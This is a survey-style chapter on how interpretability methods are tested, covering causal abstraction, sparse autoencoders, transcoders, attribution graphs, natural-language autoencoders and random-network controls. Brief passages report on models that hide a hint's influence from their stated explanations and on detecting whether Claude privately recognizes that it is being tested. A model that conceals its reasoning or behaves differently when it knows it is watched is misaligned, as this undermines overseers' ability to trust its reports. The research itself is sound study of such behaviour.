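Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They argue that removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction look bad. In the three-unit network, h3 is the correct direction, but it has a disconnected part because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along this direction gives an output of only 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears.

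This counterexample depends on leaving the new direction shorter than the original. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that a direction spans, which is equivalent to rescaling the direction to length 1. Rescaling gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which preserves the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected it to strengthen their case. The three-unit network therefore cannot settle the dispute, because the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test: removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same line.

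Wu and colleagues' more general argument is still reasonable that a disconnected part does not prove an explanation wrong, because a network could store useful information partly in directions that later layers ignore. They also note that patching the MLP direction reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several parts, so a single part is important if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference.

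Much of the disagreement is about what the explanation is for. A dormant pathway can serve someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally chooses a name. The evidence from the whole-MLP patch and the random weights makes it hard to believe that this MLP direction is part of the normal process. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version of Makelov's paper published in 2024, so the two sides may have moved closer since.

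### Many explanations for one network

Even when an intervention does not create a new pathway, several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

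One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The distance network uses the second method if its inputs are only 0 and 1. It cannot use the first because its hidden units are both zero whether the inputs are 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, so they do not record whether at least one input is 1.

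The results for the trained XOR network were less clear. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they looked for ways to label its units as logical steps that matched their activations. They found about 536 labelings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also took two algorithms and searched for ways to match each one's steps to parts of the network so that interchange interventions would succeed every time. Both algorithms fit, with 159 such matches in total.

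Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

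These counts overstate the problem for a researcher who applies all of Wang's criteria. Méloux and colleagues accepted any circuit that gave the right answers by itself, so some of the 85 probably contain unnecessary parts or omit backups. Wang's minimality and completeness criteria should rule out some of them. But those criteria don't distinguish between different labelings of the same circuit, and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

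Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that different explanations can fit the same network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions, without rejecting either. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any explanation that works. The choice matters more to someone who plans to remove a dangerous behavior, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may differ on which parts to remove. Méloux and colleagues suggest checking an explanation against several kinds of evidence, and acknowledge that their tiny networks may not represent language models.

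### Matching any network to any algorithm

An interchange test needs a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values. The simplest rule assigns each value to particular neurons. Many researchers also allow linear rules, which assign values to directions in activation space. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require the rule to be linear.

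Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, the test can be passed by any algorithm for the task. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps;
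- the network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough rule can identify the input from them, run the algorithm itself, and write in whatever activations produce the required output. The rule, rather than the network, then performs the computation described in the explanation.

The distance network does not meet the second condition. Its hidden units have the values 0 and 2 both for the inputs 3 and 5 and for the inputs 10 and 12. No rule, however complicated, could recover the larger number from those values, so the theorem does not support the explanation "find the larger number, find the smaller number, subtract". Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come much closer to meeting the condition. They also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet it, if we ignore the computer's rounding.

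They also tested the idea on the task of choosing a name. Their algorithm chooses the answer based on the order in which the names appear. They trained a separate neural network as the translation rule. With this rule, the algorithm matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. It also matched two small trained models that could not do the task, though less well.

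Perfect accuracy on an untrained model is strong evidence that the test was measuring the power of the rule. But the result has limits. The rule did poorly when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, so it had partly memorised the names. In another task, one algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy even with the complicated rule, which they think was not powerful enough. Researchers also may not be able to find a rule even when a proof shows that one exists.

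Linear rules gave more plausible results. In a model with 410 million weights, the linear rule's accuracy rose during training at roughly the same time as the model's own ability. This is a practical reason to prefer linear rules, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally. A linear rule will miss any information that a network stores nonlinearly. The linear rule also sometimes did better than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. Researchers can reduce this risk by using new names and by running the same test on an untrained copy of the model, a type of control that a later section covers.

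### Stating in advance what would refute a claim

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can reproduce and refute. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes that before looking at the final test data, researchers should fix the intervention, the place in the model where they will make it, and the result that would count against their claim. They should also choose a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable in question. Only the effect beyond the control's counts as evidence.

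Different kinds of evidence need different controls. If ablating a few parts has a large effect, researchers should compare it with the effect of ablating other parts in the same layers that are equally important in general. If patching changes the output, they should also patch in activations that carry different information, because almost any replacement activation might have changed it. If a direction predicts a variable, they should fit another direction in the same way after shuffling the variable's labels.

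Eftekharizadeh ran experiments of this kind on language models that answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favored a particular wrong option. In three models, this hint made them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but they rarely mentioned the hint when asked to explain their answers. The experiments tested whether the hint still influenced the internal process that produced the explanation.

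In the most promising case, a direction predicted the hint very accurately, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which could not represent the hint, produced 61–76% of the first direction's effect, so the random direction was too weak a control. Under the proposal, such a failure counts as "not established", because the model might use the hint in a way that the experiment did not test.

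A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, which could account for some of the difference in their effects. The experiment had also changed which option the hint named and whether the hint agreed with the model's answer at the same time. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both alternative explanations and did not change the criterion.

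## Measurements of readable substitutes for large models

Wang and colleagues could test their account of GPT-2 small because the model has only 144 attention heads. In larger models, researchers usually want parts that are smaller than a head and more meaningful than a neuron, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things (though Cammarata disputes how often). They usually train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model, and study that instead. Their findings about this substitute apply to the model only as far as the two match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

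### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x at one place in a model and rewrites them as a combination of features. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a set of them for the Qwen3 language models, using these equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction in activation space and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. The list f is much longer than x (about 16,000 or 65,000 entries in the autoencoders for the smallest model), but the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. He and colleagues used a version of σ called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, sets values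 below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

Training reduces the sum

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term is the squared error of the copy, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the price of each one. Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand. Researchers work out what a feature responds to afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

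An invented example shows how λ can change which features are active. Suppose the model has two activations, with values (2.92, 4.06) on a French text, and the autoencoder has three features: "French" with the direction (1, 0), "law" with (0, 1) and "French contracts" with (0.6, 0.8). "French" and "law" together can copy the activations exactly, with strengths of 2.92 and 4.06. "French contracts" alone, with a strength of 5, gives (3, 4), a squared error of 0.01. The total of error and penalty is 2λ for the exact copy and 0.01 + λ for the approximate one, so the single feature has the lower total whenever λ is greater than 0.01. The "French" feature is then inactive even though the text is French.

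Real autoencoders do this too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) mentions features of the type "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", where more specific features respond to the exceptions instead. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve. Features in larger sets tended to be even more specific, although those sets copied the model more accurately.

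### How much the copy loses

Researchers can measure the quality of the copy by calculating how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces (the variance explained), or by replacing the real activations with the copy and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

For the second measure, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a common score:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_copy) / (L_zero − L_clean)

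Here L is the model's average prediction error (cross-entropy, measured in natural logarithms) with the activations set to zero, replaced by the copy, or left alone. The score can look better than it should because setting a whole layer's activations to zero raises the error so much. If the three errors are 11, 3.4 and 3, the score is (11 − 3.4)/(11 − 3) = 95%. But the copy still raises the error by 0.4, which means that the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about a third in geometric average.

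The two measures can also give different results. When He and colleagues allowed 160 active features instead of 80, the variance explained hardly changed, but the model generally predicted text better. In the smallest Qwen3 model, autoencoders explained a substantial share of the variance almost everywhere, but recovered much less of the model's performance in some early layers than in later ones.

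In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan found one reason why the variance explained can be so misleading. Language models produce a few enormous activations, often at particular tokens such as the first, and these can depend very little on what the text is about. As a result, most of the variance in a layer can lie along a single direction. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.89% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders missed 33% of the remaining 0.11%, but still explained 99.96% of the total.

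Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, standard autoencoders with 64 active features missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance. These autoencoders were fairly small, so larger ones would probably miss less. Some published autoencoders also have less misleading reported scores because their developers rescaled the activations first. In Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection, the error outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported error.

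The same direction distorts the common practice of ranking features by removing each one and measuring the damage. Suppose the main signal is (100, 0), and the autoencoder builds it from two features that lean slightly to either side, as 50 × (1, 0.1) + 50 × (1, −0.1). The sideways parts, 5 and −5, cancel. Removing one feature leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which disrupts the model and makes the removed feature seem important. Another training run may build the same signal from features that lean in other directions. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in five of the ten models, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

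The remedy is to subtract the main direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-ranked features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Putting the new copies into the model damaged its predictions up to 44% less than putting in the old ones. The remedy improved the autoencoder much less than the ranking. The error outside the main direction fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested, and between a third and just over half of all features still had no match in another run.

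*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the copies' error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the original activations and a part that it cannot. Its experiments suggest that the predictable part is mostly features the autoencoder has not yet learned, along with information that many activations carry at once and that no short list of features can capture. The unpredictable part seems to be mostly mistakes the autoencoder itself introduces. A larger autoencoder could therefore reduce some of the error by learning more features, but would not necessarily make fewer mistakes of its own.

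Training autoencoders on a narrower subject also helps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained only on clinical text with general-purpose ones from Gemma Scope, both for the model Gemma-2-9B. The specialised autoencoders left a smaller error, and less of that error was linearly predictable, which suggests that they had learned more of the features that matter for medical text. This is useful when someone knows in advance which subject to examine.

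### From copying activations to imitating layers

A sparse autoencoder can show that a feature is present at some point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Transcoders address this by imitating a layer's calculation. A transcoder reads the activations x that enter an MLP block and predicts the block's output y:

f = σ(W_enc x)
ŷ = W_dec f

Training reduces ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on active features. Replacing the MLPs in this way lets researchers calculate how strongly one readable feature affects another without tracing the effect through a block of unreadable neurons.

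Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of every later MLP as well as its own. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(1) holds the activities of the features in layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) their contributions to layer ℓ. They trained transcoders of various sizes on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table describes the largest for each.

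| Model | Features | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

They then ran the 18-layer model using the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP's output, with the attention layers working as usual. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the substitute is far from the drop-in replacement that Goh described.

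Small errors in each layer are enough to cause this. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs independently preserved the answer 96% of the time, all 17 would preserve it only 50% of the time. But the errors are not independent, and they can grow from layer to layer, because a mistake in one layer gives the next layer inputs that its features weren't trained on.

### Exact agreement on a single prompt

To study a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute specifically for the prompt that produced it. They run the original model, record the difference between each transcoder prediction and the real MLP output, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

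This exactness doesn't show that the explanation is good, because adding error terms can make a wrong explanation exact too. For example, on the inputs 3 and 5, the explanation "y = x1 − x2" gives −2 while the distance network gives 2, so adding an error term of 4 makes the explanation exact. If x2 then rises to 6 and the error term stays at 4, the corrected explanation's output falls to −3 + 4 = 1, while the network's rises to 3. The quality of a substitute depends on how much its error terms contribute and whether the corrected substitute responds to changes as the original does.

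Ameisen and colleagues summarize the corrected substitute as a graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the connections into a feature add up exactly to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers group them by hand.

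In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favor "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

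The researchers tested the graph by changing the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the exact match, because an inaccurate graph could easily have predicted a change that did not happen. The researchers had also labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

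Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The quarter is their own rough estimate, made without a formal test, and the examples they published are successes. People outside Anthropic can now use the method too. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a public tool for making and testing such graphs, which its developers tried on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

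### What the graphs leave out

The error terms affect the output but have no explanation of their own. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt through features alone. The rest came from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace only 37%. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the features for refusal became active.

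Fixed attention patterns hide other steps. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but does not show how the model came to attend to it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to little more than a feature for text that follows "(B)", and omits how the model recognised the right year. The researchers had to investigate separately to find features that seem to respond to the correct option, and they still do not know exactly how the model uses them.

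Cross-layer features can also make a graph easier to read by leaving out steps that the model performs. On a prompt that matched capitals with countries, separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The average path through its graph had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. If the model really does reinforce these features over several layers, the shorter graph is less faithful.

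Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered an activation in both the original model and the corrected substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the error was already about 0.4 relative to the size of the effects, and it grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at predicting which features affect which others, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured strengths. These results support using a graph to choose which features to test, but not to predict the size of an effect many layers away.

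The labels people give features are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had mislabeled several features when working from examples of text. They had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. For most subjects, nobody can check labels this way because nobody can list every case.

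### Substitutes on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually train and score a substitute on the same kind of text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether simplified models still match the originals on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers on sequences of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open.

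An attention head finds earlier tokens by comparing a list of numbers for the current token, called the query, with a list for each earlier token, called the key. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original on almost all sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the simplified model often gave different answers from the original, which was still nearly perfect.

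The keys and queries varied little along the discarded directions, but the model's output depended on the information there. The simplified versions recorded coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. These were often enough for familiar patterns, but the model relied on finer distinctions for harder ones. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders likewise reproduced most of the variance without reproducing what most affected the model's output.

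A different simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring token, erred in the opposite direction. The original head spreads its attention over several tokens, though nearly all of it usually goes to one. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns nested to depths seen in training. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. An auditor would therefore miss some of the original's failures by relying on this simplification, whereas the first would lead them to expect failures that do not occur.

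Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models trained on the programming language Java. They simplified one head at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. For one head that seems to copy words from earlier in the program, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, and Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap.

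They did not test sparse autoencoders or transcoders, and their models were tiny. But Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could have the same problem, since a transcoder could match the model perfectly on the text it was trained on and still compute something different on other text. Training on more varied text should help as long as it includes inputs like the ones that matter, but this is hard to ensure when looking for behavior that nobody has seen yet.

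### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with English text. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. For an activation h, training reduces

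‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the description and R turns it back into an activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better copies.

As with sparse autoencoders, this objective does not reward clarity or truth. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled even as the copies improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both parts on summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalise the verbalizer for straying from that style. The copies explained 30–40% of the variance after training on the summaries alone, and 60–80% after full training. Each pair of networks covers a single layer.

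The verbalizer's wording could in principle contain a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their order. The copies became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new line ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, a prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that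 rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention the answer the model then gave, so this result is harder to explain as adding a word to the output.

But the descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about the Joseon dynasty in Korea, the verbalizer's description included a historical source that was not in the text. Broad statements about the theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by other means. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautiously worded, with the subtitle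 "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it is right about what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that trigger the activation and also claims that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, replacing the claim with a false one about the activation's purpose could leave the reconstruction score unchanged.

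The distance network is an extreme case. A reconstructor with a copy of the network can calculate the hidden activations, 0 and 2, exactly from the description "the inputs are 3 and 5". That description would get a perfect score without mentioning distance or what either unit does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this danger, since their verbalizer sometimes quotes the input. Its 500-token limit prevents it from quoting all of a long text, but it could still quote part of the text and explain nothing.

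Their own data partly support the criticism. Deleting a true statement from a description harmed the copy more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false statement related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score therefore reflects closeness to the right topic, and that true statements do better because they are usually closest. The differences were noisy, and every statement in the test was about the input text. The argument shows that false explanations could pass, but how often they do is unknown because nobody has yet measured how much the score depends on statements about the model's reasoning.

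Šekrst and Geld want a check that the explanation cannot influence. The California experiment comes close, because the description predicted a change in the original model's answer and the prediction could have been wrong. They concede, however, that the altered features belonged to the transcoder. They propose reporting what identifies a state separately from claims about its role, and treating those claims as unverified until an intervention has tested them. Reports should also include the error rate for statements that people can check, and the evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. The method itself could make some of these tests easy to run. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score is not evidence for that claim. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves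 as the claim predicts.

The steering experiments with rhymes and rewards already do this, so the criticism applies mainly to descriptions that nobody has tested. Even a successful test can leave more than one interpretation possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 represents a conversation as a test of its behavior without saying so in its answer. The descriptions mentioned testing less often on real conversations than on most of the tests, and making the test prompts more realistic usually reduced these mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracks whether a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way. To distinguish between these interpretations, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but are not tests, and tests that look like ordinary use but that the model has some other reason to recognize.

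## Control tests with random networks and networks whose workings are known

Explanations of large models are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can therefore test their methods on networks they already know something about. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds the same things there as in a trained network, it is not detecting what training added. A network built from a written program carries out that program, so a good method should recover the program.

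### Heat maps of untrained networks

Many methods for explaining image classifiers produce saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step, they made a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

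Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. But Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network.

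For methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the result depended on whether the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. In the distance network, for example, the gradients for the inputs x1 = 3 and x2 = 5 are −1 and 1, so the products are −3 and 5. Replacing the second unit's outgoing weight with a random value of −0.7 changes the products to 2.1 and −3.5. Both signs flip, but the relative sizes stay the same (2.1/3.5 = 3/5), so a map that displays only sizes looks identical. Similarly, in Inception v3, the shape of a bird remained visible after several steps, although the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately.

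Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned no general connection between the digit's shape and its label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that randomising the weights changed the explanations from every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified.

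### Objections to the randomisation test

Most ImageNet photographs have one object in the middle. An untrained network may respond to that object too, so a map that highlights it could be correct for both a trained and an untrained network. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained one, so the method's maps do depend on the weights, at least on images like these. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method that ignores the network is useless for explaining it. But plain gradients also passed their version of the test, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

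In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic problem with the test: any change in the map improves the score. A method that produced random dots would score extremely well. Gradient maps are noisy, and Binder and colleagues think this partly explains why these maps do so well.

They also point out that randomising the layers nearest the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If those earlier layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation. They also covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the classifier's answer. In this test, Guided Backprop identified the important parts much better than plain gradients did.

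These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But the argument about intact layers does not apply to a map that stays the same once every layer is random.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same test to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and made several random versions of each. In one version, they randomised everything except the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) and the final layer, which turns activations back into tokens. In another, they randomised those too. As a further control, they gave the trained model new random numbers each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

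To score a feature, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. It then used the description to judge whether the marked words in other passages had activated the feature. The researchers scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, features from random and trained networks got similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, features from the random networks scored lower than those from the trained ones.

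The descriptions can be accurate because random layers scramble a token's numbers in the same way each time. For example, one feature in a random network responded to the word "small", and another to "tasks". Suppose the activations are x = Dz, where z lists which few features are active and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the directions change but the same features stay active. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with ReLU units can make their inputs sparser, but they do not know which effect matters more.

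On this account, the autoencoder may be describing the random network faithfully, since the network does little except pass on which word it was given. A high score would then not be evidence that the network had learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, such as those in phrases about economic development, whereas in random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They accept that autoencoders capture more from trained models than from random ones, and cite an earlier study of chess in which trained networks had a large advantage.

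Some methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in a model's activations without training an autoencoder. None of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery on random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did on a random version of Mistral 7B. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for random models and 0.76 to 0.84 for trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings, which persist through the random layers.

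### Autoencoders with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model but makes part of the autoencoder random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses this control with Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the paper's main comparison.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
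| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches generally came from a version in which each feature's direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This autoencoder could still learn a great deal. The layer has 2,304 activations, and in that many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with that feature.

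Autoencoders with fixed random directions are a better control. They explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, so training does improve both measures. But at one setting they detected concepts as well as the fully trained autoencoder, with both scoring 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, almost any concept will correlate with some feature by chance. A good score for detecting concepts is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

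### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, a common practice at the time, to show how misleading it could be.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need similar statistical discipline. It proposes testing each finding against a null hypothesis, namely that a network with random weights would produce an equally good result. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculate

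p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. If 4 out of 100 do, then p = 5/101, or about 0.05. Even 20 random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, provided that none of them matches the trained one (1/21 ≈ 0.048).

The paper applies this to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes on a random network can work because the network still passes on which words a review contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative review. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on random networks.

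A third test used activations in Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

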